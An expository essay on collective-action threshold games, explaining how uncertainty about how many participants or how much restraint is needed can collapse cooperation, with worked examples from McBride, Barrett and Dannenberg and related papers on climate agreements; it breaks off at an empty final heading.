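# Uncertainty about how many participants are needed and the collapse of collective restraint

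## Threshold games and the kinds of uncertainty in them

Some shared dangers recede only if enough parties hold back. A fish stock survives if the fleets together leave enough fish in the sea, and an orbit around the Earth stays usable if space programs together leave little enough debris in it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) gives these examples alongside the one it studies, greenhouse gas emissions. An agreement among states to limit dangerous AI development could have the same structure. A party that holds back gives something up, while the benefit goes to everyone, so each party has reason to ask whether its own sacrifice will make any difference. The answer depends heavily on what the parties know about how much restraint is enough.

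If five people all know that an effort succeeds once three of them take part, three can join and stay, because each of the three can see that the effort fails without her. If they know only that the number needed is between one and five, with each equally likely, participation may collapse, even though the average is still three and the danger and the cost of acting are the same. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, compared these two cases and calculated that participation drops from three to zero if the cost of joining is high enough relative to the prize. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, cooperation also collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was.

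The terms for this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Restraint means holding back in a way that requires some sacrifice and lowers a shared danger, such as cutting emissions, not building a weapon, or limiting the training of AI systems. In experiments, it is usually money that a player contributes. In a threshold game, players secure a shared benefit, or avoid a shared disaster, only if their total restraint reaches a set level. If each player can only join or stay out, that level is a number of players, called the participation threshold.

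### Five players, three of whom must join

Five players choose at the same time whether to join an effort. Joining costs 3. If at least three join, the effort succeeds and each of the five gains 10, including any who stayed out. If fewer than three join, nobody gains anything and each joiner still loses 3. If *c* is the cost of joining and *v* is the value of success to each player, the cost-to-stake ratio *c/v* is 0.3.

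Palfrey and Rosenthal introduced the general form of this game, with any number of players and any known threshold, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). Everyone enjoys a public good once it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it, and if the good is discrete, the group gets all of it or none. Most later work on unknown thresholds starts from their model.

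Whether a player should join depends on how many of the other four do. McBride distinguishes three cases: a lost cause, where the effort fails even if she joins; a pivotal position, where it succeeds only if she joins; and a redundant position, where it succeeds without her.

| | Lost cause (0 or 1 others join) | Pivotal (exactly 2 others join) | Redundant (3 or 4 others join) |
|---|---|---|---|
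| She joins | −*c* = −3 | *v* − *c* = 7 | *v* − *c* = 7 |
| She stays out | 0 | 0 | *v* = 10 |
| Better choice | stay out | join | stay out |

Joining is the better choice only when she is pivotal. If the group would miss the threshold even with her, she loses 3 and gains nothing, and if it would reach the threshold without her, she gives up 3 for a benefit she would have received anyway.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing her own choice alone, and the table lets us check every possible number of joiners. "Nobody joins" is an equilibrium because each player faces a lost cause, since a lone joiner would lose 3 and the effort would still fail. Exactly three joining is also an equilibrium. Each joiner sees two others in and is pivotal, so by leaving she would save 3 but lose 10. Each of the two outsiders sees three others in and is redundant, so she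 has no reason to join. No other number of joiners is an equilibrium. A single joiner would do better to leave. When two have joined, either of them would do better to leave, and any of the three outsiders would do better to join. When four or five have joined, every joiner is redundant and would do better to leave.

So the same game, with the same payoffs and full knowledge of the threshold, can succeed or achieve nothing, even though everyone prefers success. The players also have to settle who joins, because joiners finish with 7 and outsiders with 10, and any of ten different trios could meet the threshold. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that the efficient number of joiners, exactly enough to meet the threshold, is always an equilibrium. They also studied a variant in which joiners get their money back if too few come forward. The refund adds equilibria, such as one in which a single player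 joins alone and loses nothing. It doesn't change the last column of the table, and each player would still like somebody else to pay, which McBride notes is true of refunds in general.

If the five cannot talk or take turns, they have no way to pick a trio, and the natural thing to study is a situation in which every player joins with the same probability *p*. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, work out this case. A player will leave her choice to chance only if joining and staying out are worth the same to her, which happens when her probability of being pivotal equals *c/v*. In the five-player example she is pivotal when exactly two of the four others join. Two players can come out of four in six ways, so the condition is

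6*p*²(1 − *p*)² = 0.3,

and it has two solutions, *p* ≈ 0.34 and *p* ≈ 0.66. Even at the better one the effort succeeds only about 78 percent of the time, and a player gets about 5.9 on average, against 8.2 when a trio has settled the matter. The left side of the equation can never exceed 0.375. If joining cost more than 3.75, then, there would be no such solution, and players who all behaved alike would all stay out.

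Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for a fixed threshold, both the chance of success and the average payoff in the best of these symmetric equilibria fall as the group grows. Palfrey and Rosenthal had already found that equilibria in which players randomize tend to disappear in large groups. Knowing the threshold therefore guarantees that a stable, successful outcome exists, but not that the players will reach it.

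### Coordination games and prisoners' dilemmas

The more familiar model of failed cooperation is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and arranges the charges so that each is better off confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

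Removing the threshold turns the five-player example into a prisoners' dilemma. If each joiner adds 2 to what every player receives, five joiners still produce 10 for each player. But a joiner gives up 3 and gets back 2, a loss of 1 however many others join. All five therefore stay out and get nothing, though each would get 7 if all joined. Assurances do not help, because a player who is certain that the other four will join gets 7 by joining and 8 by staying out.

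Now put the threshold back and raise it to five, so that the effort needs everybody. The redundant column drops out of the table, because four others are never enough. A player who expects the other four to join is pivotal and joins. "All five join" is then an equilibrium, as is "nobody joins", and nobody can ride free on the rest. A game in which restraint by all is an equilibrium is a coordination game, or assurance game, since all that the players need is assurance about one another. (At the opposite extreme, where one joiner is enough, economists speak of the volunteer's dilemma.)

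The best-known coordination game is the stag hunt, which Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only together, and any of them can leave to chase a hare alone. In Skyrms's example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, the deer is worth 4 to each hunter if both stay, and a hunter who waits for it alone gets 0. A hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to leave as to stay expects 2 from the deer and should take the hare. Staying is the better choice only if he thinks the chance that his partner will stay is above three in four. If he were sure his partner would stay, he would gain nothing by leaving, so only doubt about his partner can give him a reason to leave.

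That doubt grows with the size of the group. Skyrms cites Hume, who thought that two neighbors could easily agree to drain a meadow and that a thousand could not. With the numbers from the five-player game, a player should join an effort that needs everyone if she thinks the chance that all the others will join is above 0.3. If there is only one other player, he needs to be just over 30 percent likely to join. If there are four others who decide independently, she must think each of them at least 74 percent likely to join, and if there are 999, about 99.9 percent. Requiring everyone to join removes the temptation to free ride, but it also lets any single defector wreck the effort.

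The game with three joiners out of five lies between these two types. Unlike in the prisoners' dilemma, joining is not always a losing move, but restraint by all five is not stable because two of them would be redundant. Usage of the names varies, and Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, also use the name stag hunt for games in which fewer than all the players suffice.

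Redundant players are less of a problem when players can divide restraint into small amounts. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes a two-player recycling game in which each player has 56 items and the pair earns its reward only if it recycles at least 84 correctly. Any split that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium. One player can recycle 56 and the other 28, but both can also recycle 42, and then each is pivotal for the last item. Barrett and Dannenberg's model of climate negotiations is similar. It is an equilibrium for every country to cut nothing, and also for each to cut an equal share of the total that just avoids catastrophe. Without the catastrophe, the countries would be in a prisoners' dilemma. A known threshold turns the dilemma into a coordination game if the loss beyond it is large enough.

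Repetition can also produce a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoners' dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on, can expect 7.5 each. A constant defector can expect only 7 against such a player, so he has no reason to defect if he expects to meet one. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each, and neither gains by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the players still need to trust each other to reach the better one.

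### Four things the players may not know

In all these games the players know the rules. Real parties may lack several different kinds of information, and discussions of "uncertainty" in collective action often conflate them.

Players may not know how many participants success requires. McBride's examples are neighbors who do not know how many signatures will move a local government and plotters who do not know how large a faction must be to topple a dictator. In the five-player game, a player who knew that exactly two others would join still could not tell which column of the table she was in. Her case for joining would depend on how her probability of being pivotal compared with the cost-to-stake ratio.

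They may not know how much total restraint success requires. Knowing the total is equivalent to knowing how many participants are needed if each contributes the same fixed amount, but not if parties differ in size or can choose how far to hold back. Makers of a dangerous product might know that all of them must take part but not how much each must cut. Countries might agree on the total cut in emissions but not know how many of them it would take to deliver it. A threshold stated in one unit can also remain uncertain in another. The 2009 Copenhagen Accord named a temperature rise of 2 degrees Celsius, but countries control only their emissions, and, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out, the effect of emissions on temperature is uncertain. The term "threshold uncertainty" covers uncertainty about both the number of participants and the amount of restraint needed.

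Impact uncertainty, which means not knowing how bad failure would be, changes little in these models. Suppose that success in the five-player game is worth either 5 or 15, with equal odds. A pivotal player still gives up 3 for something worth 10 on average, so she still joins, and her best choice in the other columns of the table is also unchanged. Barrett and Dannenberg's model likewise replaces the certain loss with the expected one. Barrett (2013) found that uncertainty about the impact of a catastrophe did not affect the ability of treaties to coordinate countries, while uncertainty about the threshold normally destroyed it. The argument assumes that players care only about averages and that the average stays well above the 3 a player gives up by joining, though a player who knew for certain that success was worth less than 3 would not join either.

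Strategic uncertainty means not knowing what the other players will do. It is present even when everyone knows the threshold and the stakes, as in the stag hunt. It has many sources, and McBride lists earlier studies of players who do not know how altruistic the others are, what joining costs them, or how much they value the result. Threshold uncertainty and strategic uncertainty can both make a player worry that her effort will be wasted, but the remedies differ. In a coordination game talk can be enough, because a player who expects the others to keep their word wants to keep hers. But promises cannot reveal a threshold set by nature. Even if five players published binding decisions in advance, they would not know whether three or five participants were needed.

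Players who do not know the threshold may still know the odds of each possible value. If the number of joiners required is drawn from a bag of five slips numbered one to five, a player knows that each value has a one-in-five chance and can calculate accordingly. If a stranger chose the slips, she does not know the odds either. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues call this second condition ambiguity, and in their experiment it hurt cooperation more than known odds did. Economists often use "risk" for known odds and "uncertainty" for unknown ones. McBride acknowledges that his own subject is risk by this usage, but he calls it uncertainty because earlier papers on unknown thresholds did. "Threshold uncertainty" in this literature therefore usually means that players know the odds of each threshold. Climate negotiators are closer to ambiguity, since scientists disagree about which temperature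 is dangerous and share no common set of odds.

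## Theory: how many participants join when the number needed is unknown

A player who does not know the threshold cannot be sure whether she is pivotal, but she can work out the probability that she is if she knows the odds of each possible threshold. McBride's *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (2006) added this uncertainty to Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, and he restated the results in 2010 with the five-player examples used below.

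### When one player should join

Joining costs *c* whatever happens, and it changes the outcome only if the player turns out to be pivotal. If she joins, the effort succeeds when she is pivotal and when she is redundant, so she expects

*v* × [Pr(pivotal) + Pr(redundant)] − *c*.

If she stays out, it succeeds only when she is redundant, so she expects

*v* × Pr(redundant).

The chance of being redundant appears in both lines and cancels. Joining is therefore at least as good as staying out if

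Pr(pivotal) ≥ *c/v*.

With a cost of 3 and a stake of 10, a player joins only if she sees at least a 30 percent chance of being pivotal. (McBride assumes that an indifferent player joins.) Her overall confidence in the effort doesn't affect her choice. If she thinks it is 95 percent likely to succeed with her and 93 percent likely to succeed without her, she has no reason to join.

### How many players join

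Let *f*(*k*) be the probability that success requires exactly *k* participants. Suppose that *C* players join and that everyone expects this. Each joiner sees *C* − 1 others in, so she is pivotal if the threshold is exactly *C*, which has probability *f*(*C*). Each outsider sees *C* players in, so she would be pivotal if the threshold were *C* + 1, which has probability *f*(*C* + 1). Nobody wants to change her choice if

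*f*(*C*) ≥ *c/v* and *f*(*C* + 1) < *c/v*.

Only half of this condition applies at the two extremes. Nobody joining is an equilibrium if *f*(1) < *c/v*, because there are no joiners to leave. Everybody joining is an equilibrium if *f*(*n*) ≥ *c/v*, where *n* is the group size, because there are no outsiders to join. The same condition covers a known threshold of three, where *f*(3) is 1 and every other probability is 0, so three players join as long as the cost is below the stake.

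McBride compares that case with two others that have the same average threshold. In one, the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, and in the other it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. The table gives the largest equilibrium number of joiners in each case.

| Cost-to-stake ratio | Threshold known to be 3 | 2, 3 or 4, equally likely | 1 to 5, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
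| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the middle column, the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. A ratio of 0.45 is above one third, so no player is likely enough to be pivotal and everyone stays out. At 0.3, four players join. A joiner who left would save 3 but lose 3.33 on average, because the chance of success would fall from certainty to two in three. The fifth player stays out because four are always enough. Three joiners would not be stable, since either outsider could pay 3 to raise the chance of success from two in three to certainty.

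Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5. At a ratio of 0.3, a player who joins pays 3 to raise the chance of winning 10 by 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 to her. All five therefore stay out and get nothing, although if all five joined, success would be certain and each would finish with 7. These are exactly the payoffs of the prisoners' dilemma that came from removing the threshold, because each additional joiner raises the chance of success by the same amount.

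At a ratio of 0.15, the cost is 1.5 and the gain is still 2, so everyone joins. McBride (2004), in a draft of *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, observes that in this column a player's chance of being pivotal is one in five whatever she expects the others to do. Whether she should join therefore does not depend on trusting them, as it does in a stag hunt.

### How wide a range the players can bear

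If the possible thresholds are equally likely and there are *m* of them, each has probability 1/*m*, and the condition for joining becomes

*m* ≤ *v/c*.

Players join only if the number of possible thresholds is no more than the stake divided by the cost of joining. With a stake of 10 and a cost of 3, they join when there are three possible thresholds but not when there are four. When they do join, the number of joiners equals the highest possible threshold, because each additional joiner within the range is equally likely to be pivotal. If the highest possible threshold exceeds the size of the group, everybody joins and the effort may still fail. For example, if five players think that 4, 5 or 6 participants are equally likely to be needed, all five join at the same stake and cost, and the effort fails one time in three.

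The stake required depends on the number of possible values of the threshold, so the same percentage uncertainty is a much greater obstacle to joining in a large group. A threshold between two and four out of five players has three possible values, so the stake must be at least three times the cost. A threshold between 40 and 80 out of a hundred has 41 possible values, so the stake must be at least 41 times the cost.

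Uncertainty therefore eliminates participation when the stakes are modest and can raise it when they are high. Even when the stakes are fixed, the effect can change direction. In the middle row of the table, the number who join rises from three to four and then falls to zero as the range widens. McBride (2006) shows that uncertainty has a non-monotonic effect on both contributions and welfare, meaning that more uncertainty can raise or lower either one.

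The same example, with a cost of 3 and a stake of 10, shows how uncertainty affects welfare. If the threshold is known to be 3, three players join and the group's total gain is 50 − 9 = 41. If the threshold is 3 with a probability of 60 percent, and 2 or 4 with a probability of 20 percent each, three players still join, because a fourth would have only a 20 percent chance of being pivotal. The effort then fails one time in five, and the total falls to 31. If the odds are spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, the fourth player's chance of being pivotal rises to a third, so she joins. Success is certain again, and the total rises to 38. If the odds are spread evenly over 1 to 5, the total falls to zero.

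McBride's draft gives a general theorem comparing two probability distributions for the threshold that have the same average and a single peak each, where the group is always large enough to meet the threshold. The wider distribution puts more probability on high thresholds, so the last players who would need to join are more likely to be pivotal. If *c/v* is below some cutoff, at least as many players join under the wider distribution. If the narrower distribution also has the higher peak, then above another cutoff the wider one brings no more joiners, and often fewer. In the five-player example, going from a known threshold to three equally likely values raises participation when *c/v* is at most one third and ends it above that. Going from three values to five raises participation when *c/v* is at most one fifth. Uncertainty therefore raises participation only when the stakes are several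 times the cost, and McBride's laboratory test gave the predictions limited support.

### Uneven odds

People who are uncertain about a threshold usually think some values more likely than others. Suppose the probability is 40 percent that three participants are needed, 20 percent each for two and four, and 10 percent each for one and five. If *c/v* is 0.3, three players join. Each has a 40 percent chance of being pivotal, but a fourth would have only a 20 percent chance, so she stays out and the effort fails 30 percent of the time. Her joining would have cost 3 and been worth 2 to each of the five players, a total of 10. McBride shows that too few players join whenever the next one's chance of being pivotal lies between *c/nv* and *c/v*, here 0.06 and 0.3. Above *c/v* she would join for her own sake, and below *c/nv* her joining would cost more than the group gained.

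If the probability distribution of the number needed has a single peak, any equilibrium in which somebody joins must be at or above that peak, because the last joiner has to be more likely to be pivotal than the next outsider. Past the peak, joining stops when the next participant's chance of being pivotal would fall below *c/v*. Nobody beyond that point has a reason to join as insurance, even if there is a real possibility that many more are needed.

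The loss can be large when the odds have a long tail. In a five-player example from McBride's draft, there is a 54 percent chance that one participant is enough, and the chances that exactly two, three, four or five are needed are 13, 12, 11 and 10 percent. The stake is 10 and joining costs 1.4, so a player gains by joining only if that raises the chance of success by more than 14 percentage points. In one equilibrium a single player joins, and the other four stay out because a second participant would add only 13 points. The players then get 5.1 each on average, against 8.6 if all five joined. In another equilibrium, each player joins with a probability of about one half, and they get about 6.4 each because more of them join on average.

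When the odds have two peaks, the group can get stuck at the lower one. Suppose some experts think one participant is enough and others think all five are needed. The players put 40 percent on each of these views, 10 percent on four, and 5 percent each on two and three. At a ratio of 0.3, there is an equilibrium with one joiner and another with five, and everyone prefers the one with five. But if only one player has joined, a second has a 5 percent chance of being pivotal, and so would a third. Nobody will follow the first unless she expects the whole group to join. McBride notes that there can be several equilibria when the odds have more than one peak, and that the one with the most joiners is best for the group.

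### Nobody joining

Nobody joining remains an equilibrium whenever a lone participant would have too small a chance of succeeding, that is, whenever *f*(1) < *c/v*. This is true in eight of the nine cells of the table. The exception is at the bottom right, where a single joiner has a one-in-five chance and needs only 15 percent. The other cells with joiners in them still have a second equilibrium with none, so the players need assurance about one another as well as favorable odds. (In the two-peaked example, a lone joiner has a 40 percent chance and somebody will always go first.)

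Uncertainty about the threshold can make doubt about how many others will join more damaging. If the threshold is known to be 3 and the ratio is 0.3, a player should join if she thinks it at least 30 percent likely that exactly two others will. If the threshold is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, she has a one-in-three chance of being pivotal when one, two or three others join, so she should join only if she is at least 90 percent sure that one to three others will.

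The difference matters if the players cannot settle who joins and each joins with the same probability *p*. With a known threshold and a ratio of 0.3, *p* was 0.66 in the better equilibrium. With thresholds of 2, 3 or 4, a player's chance of being pivotal is

[1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴] / 3,

which never exceeds 0.292. No positive *p* makes joining worthwhile, so all five stay out. The equilibrium with four joiners, which looked like an improvement on three, is available only to a group that can agree on who the four are. At a ratio of 0.15 the benefit of uncertainty returns. The better equilibrium has each player joining with a probability of 0.80 if the threshold is known, 0.86 if it may be 2, 3 or 4, and 1 if it may be anything from 1 to 5. McBride's draft finds the same pattern for such equilibria in general, with cutoffs of their own.

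The main result holds under two changes to the set-up. Letting the players move in turn preserves every equilibrium in which no player randomizes, because players see who has already joined but learn nothing about the threshold. Players who dislike risk worry less about joining needlessly and more about joining a group that falls short of the threshold, since they then pay the cost of joining and get no prize. They therefore want a higher chance of being pivotal when few others have joined.

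### Contributions of any size, and refunds

In McBride's game, each player either participates or doesn't, and participants never get their costs back. Earlier work on unknown thresholds let people give any amount. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) considers cases such as a firm fighting a lawsuit that will set a precedent for others, where more money makes winning more likely but no fixed sum guarantees it. If the cost of a public good is known, the best equilibria provide it efficiently. Nitzan and Romano found that when the cost is uncertain, people often contribute too little in every equilibrium. They always do so if there is enough uncertainty, and for some distributions an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty is enough.

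*Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) gives a player's payoff in that model as (*v* − *x*) × *F*(*X*), where *v* is the good's value to the player, *x* is her contribution, *X* is the total, and *F*(*X*) is the probability that the total covers the cost. A player pays only if the good is provided. Suppose that five players each value it at 10 and that its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. The good is worth 50 to the group, so they should pay for it at any cost in that range. But if one player offers one more unit, the chance of success rises by only 1/50, which is worth (10 − *x*)/50 to her, and she pays that unit with probability *X*/50. She therefore stops raising her offer when 10 − *x* = *X*. If all five give the same, each offers 1.67, the total is 8.33, and the good is provided one time in six. Adding more players doesn't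 help much, because the total always stays below 10, the value of the good to a single player.

The same reasoning explains why a little uncertainty can be enough. If the probability of each cost falls toward zero near the highest possible cost, the last unit that the group could give adds almost nothing to the chance of success, and its contributor will almost certainly have to pay it. Barbieri and Malueg point out that *F*(*X*) can be read as the quantity of an ordinary public good that grows smoothly with every contribution. The model then has the same form as the standard economic model of voluntary giving, in which people give too little. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) accordingly write in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* that uncertain thresholds can restore the incentive to free ride.

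Nitzan and Romano's conclusion sounds more pessimistic than McBride's, but the two are compatible. In McBride's game too, participation eventually fails if the stake is fixed and the range keeps widening, and if the range is fixed, a large enough stake restores it. A similar limit on the width of the range applies to amounts of restraint. The models differ in how cooperation fails. In the example with a cost between 0 and 50, contributions shrink but do not vanish, whereas McBride's players go from full participation to none as soon as *c/v* passes 1/*m*.

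Much of that difference comes from the refund. Suppose that McBride's joiners also got their cost back after a failure. A player who joins then pays *c* only if the effort succeeds, and the condition for the last joiner becomes

*f*(*C*) / *F*(*C*) ≥ *c/v*,

where *F*(*C*) is the probability that *C* participants are enough. With thresholds of 1 to 5 equally likely and a ratio of 0.3, the left side is 1 for the first joiner, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Three players join and the effort succeeds 60 percent of the time, where without refunds nobody would have joined. Refunds are not always possible, however. McBride notes that they suit contributions of money better than contributions of time and effort.

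### The average threshold

Suleiman (1997), in *Provision of step-level public goods under uncertainty*, also let each member of a group choose how much of a sum of money to give, with a random threshold whose odds everyone knows. He compared three accounts of how a member decides, one based on her own expected gain, one cooperative and one strategic. Predicted contributions depend heavily on which account is used. In the game that Dannenberg and colleagues designed, six players with 40 euros each lose 90 percent of what they have left if they miss a threshold that is equally likely to be 0, 20, 40, ..., 240. A group that maximized its joint payoff would give 100 and succeed 46 percent of the time. If each player instead looks after herself and the game is treated as a single decision, the only equilibria are at totals of 0, 20 and 40.

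According to McBride's draft, Suleiman's result for equally likely thresholds resembles Nitzan and Romano's in that a modest increase in uncertainty often goes with higher contributions. The effect can depend on the average threshold, partly because a group may be too small to meet the highest possible threshold. In the five-player game at a ratio of 0.3, replacing a known threshold of 2 with equal odds of 1, 2 or 3 raises the number of joiners from two to three, and success remains certain. Replacing a known threshold of 5 with equal odds of 4, 5 or 6 cannot raise the number of joiners, because there are only five players, and the chance of success falls to two thirds. Suleiman and two colleagues later found in the laboratory that more uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low and tended to lower them when it was high.

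### Stakes that only the player knows

Barbieri and Malueg (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, dropped the assumption made so far that every player knows what success is worth to the others. Each player knows only her own valuation and the probabilities of the others' possible valuations. She may give any amount, and she gets it back if the total falls short of the threshold. When the threshold is known, games of this kind usually have many equilibria, and economists had mostly been able to solve them only for two players whose valuations have the same probabilities. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, there is exactly one equilibrium for any number of players. Each player gives half of the amount by which her own valuation exceeds the total she expects from the others, or nothing if it does not,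 so she has to forecast only their average contributions.

The single equilibrium is inefficient. In an example from the 2009 draft of the same paper, two players each value the good at an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The good is worth providing half the time, but the players provide it in only about a third of those cases, or about 17 percent of the time overall.

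When players don't know how much the others value the good, the shortfall is slightly smaller. If both players are known to value the good at 0.5, each gives 0.167 on average. If their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each gives 0.172, and if each valuation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each gives 0.2. Spreading the valuations out raises the average because players with high valuations give more, while those with low valuations cannot give less than nothing. Adding a participant also raises the total, and although the original members each give less, none of them is worse off. By contrast, Nöldeke and Peña found that when the threshold is known and fixed and players join at random, their chance of success falls as the group grows.

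Barbieri and Malueg conclude that contributions fall short mainly because of free riding rather than private valuations. They also prove that when the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the equilibrium is inefficient for every distribution of valuations and every number of players, even by a standard that accounts for valuations being private.

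## Theory: how much restraint is offered when the amount needed is unknown

McBride's players can only join or stay out, but governments can also choose how far to go, for example how deeply to cut emissions or how much of a dangerous activity to give up. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, analyzed that choice for countries facing a climate catastrophe. He and Astrid Dannenberg then built a simpler version to test in a laboratory.

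### A known threshold

In Barrett's model, *N* identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions. Cutting *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Here *c* sets how fast that cost rises and is no longer the cost of joining. Each unit cut by any country is worth *b* to every country because it slows gradual warming. Each country also loses *X* if the total cut, *Q*, falls short of the threshold needed to avoid catastrophe.

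His numerical example has 20 countries, with *b* and *c* both equal to 1. Without a catastrophe, each country would cut 1 unit, where the cost of the last unit equals the country's own benefit from it. Each unit is worth 1 to each of the 20 countries, so the group would do best if each country cut 20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because self-interest produces a total cut of 20 when the best total is 400.

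Now add a catastrophe with a known threshold of 600, or 30 units per country. Suppose that the other 19 countries cut 30 each. A country that does the same pays 450. If it cuts only 1 unit, it saves 449.5 but forgoes 29 in slower warming, a net gain of 420.5, and it suffers the catastrophe. It therefore does its part if *X* is at least 420.5. In general, meeting a known threshold *T* is an equilibrium if

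*X* ≥ (*c*/2) × (*T*/*N* − *b*/*c*)².

Cutting 30 units each instead of 20 costs every country 250 more and brings it 200 in slower warming, so avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for everyone once *X* exceeds 50. When *X* is between 50 and 420.5, the countries are still in a prisoners' dilemma. Above 420.5, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which each cuts 30 and one in which each cuts 1.

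The zone between 50 and 420.5 exists only because cuts also slow gradual warming. Without this side benefit, both figures would be 450. In Barrett's formulas, the side benefit opens the zone by lowering the group's hurdle from 450 to 50, while reducing a country's incentive to defect only slightly, from 450 to 420.5. Barrett instead explains the zone by arguing that the side benefit increases that incentive.

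### The dividing line

When the threshold is uncertain, each country has to decide whether to hold back the last unit. The answer is easiest to see in the game in Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Ten players each hold ten cheap poker chips, which cost €0.10 to contribute, and ten expensive ones, which cost €1. Every chip contributed pays €0.05 to each player. If the total misses the threshold, each player loses €15. The threshold is around 150 chips, so the group cannot reach it with cheap chips alone.

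Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between *Q*min and *Q*max, and that the players together contribute exactly *Q*max. They are certain to be safe. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves its cost, *c*B, and forgoes the benefit *b* that it would have brought her. Her net saving is *c*B − *b*. The chance of missing the threshold rises from zero to 1/(*Q*max − *Q*min), which costs her *X*/(*Q*max − *Q*min) on average. Full restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if

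*X* / (*Q*max − *Q*min) ≥ *c*B − *b*.

The condition can also be written as a limit on the width of the range:

*Q*max − *Q*min ≤ *X* / (*c*B − *b*).

The right side is the cutoff. Every expensive chip within the range costs the same and reduces the risk by the same amount, so a player who would keep one would keep them all. This is the pivotal-probability rule from McBride's game, applied to the last unit of restraint instead of the last participant.

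In the experiment, the dividing line is a threshold range 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €0.95 but loses €1.50 on average, so she contributes it. If it lies between 140 and 160, she still saves €0.95 but loses only €0.75. Starting from 16 chips each, every player would then keep her six expensive chips. The total would fall to 100, well below the lowest possible threshold, so the cheap chips would no longer reduce the risk. Each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to the player who gives it, so the players would keep those too. Each player would lose €4, whereas each would have gained €12 if all ten had contributed 16 chips. In the laboratory, groups behaved very differently on the two sides of the line.

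A known threshold deters free riding because withholding a single chip can trigger the whole loss. If the players know that they need 150 and each has contributed 15, a player who withholds one chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding a chip raises the probability of the same €15 loss by only about one percentage point, so her expected loss is €0.15.

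The group as a whole still does best by eliminating the risk. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, an additional expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group, because it lowers the ten players' expected losses by €1.50 in total and brings them €0.50 in direct benefits. It is worth only €0.20 to the player who gives it. Uncertainty can thus raise the amount of restraint that is best for the group, from the 150 chips needed under certainty to 200, while reducing the amount its members offer.

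As in McBride's game, the limit does not grow with the group, so a large group has to know its threshold much more precisely. A limit of 15.8 chips is about a tenth of the total if ten players need 150 chips, but only about 1 percent if a hundred players with the same stakes need 1,500.

### Uncertain losses and smoothly rising risks

As in the five-player game, uncertainty about the size of the loss changes nothing for players who care only about averages, because *X* appears in the dividing line only multiplied by a probability. Barrett cites the Millennium Bug as a known threshold with uncertain damage, since everybody knew the date but nobody knew how bad the failures would be. Barrett and Dannenberg found in an experiment that cooperation survived this kind of uncertainty.

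This result requires the average loss to stay the same. If there is an even chance that crossing the threshold would do no harm, the average loss is halved, and so is the dividing line. The average must also exist, and Barrett notes that it does not for some distributions with very fat tails, in which extreme losses are not rare enough.

A danger that has no threshold can create the same weak incentive. In the chip game, when the total *Q* lies within the range, each player's expected loss is

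*X* × (*Q*max − *Q*) / (*Q*max − *Q*min).

The equilibria would be the same if the risk fell gradually with restraint instead of dropping at an unknown threshold. If the chance of disaster is 1 when total restraint is *Q*min or less and falls steadily to 0 as restraint rises to *Q*max, the expected loss has the same formula as before, so each choice has the same expected payoff. The same holds if the damage is certain but shrinks steadily from *X* to nothing over that range. In all three cases, players who care only about expected payoffs respond to how much an extra unit of restraint reduces the expected loss. Barrett likewise points out that uncertainty about the threshold makes expected damage continuous, which brings back the pessimistic results that economists had already derived for treaties on gradual warming.

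Better knowledge of the threshold can therefore help only if the threshold is sharp, or at least if the risk rises steeply over a narrow range. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would "solve" the problem by setting off a catastrophe with certainty at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. Thomas Schelling told him that the idea recalled an old speculation about nuclear weapons. If the atmosphere could absorb only a certain number of explosions before a great flash killed everyone, and if people knew that number, the nuclear powers could set off enough weapons to approach it, after which nobody would dare to use another.

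People may still respond to an uncertain threshold more than these calculations suggest. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, laboratory groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. If the game without a threshold also lacks the catastrophic loss, the difference may be due to the size of the possible loss as much as to the presence of a threshold.

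### Barrett's numerical case, recomputed

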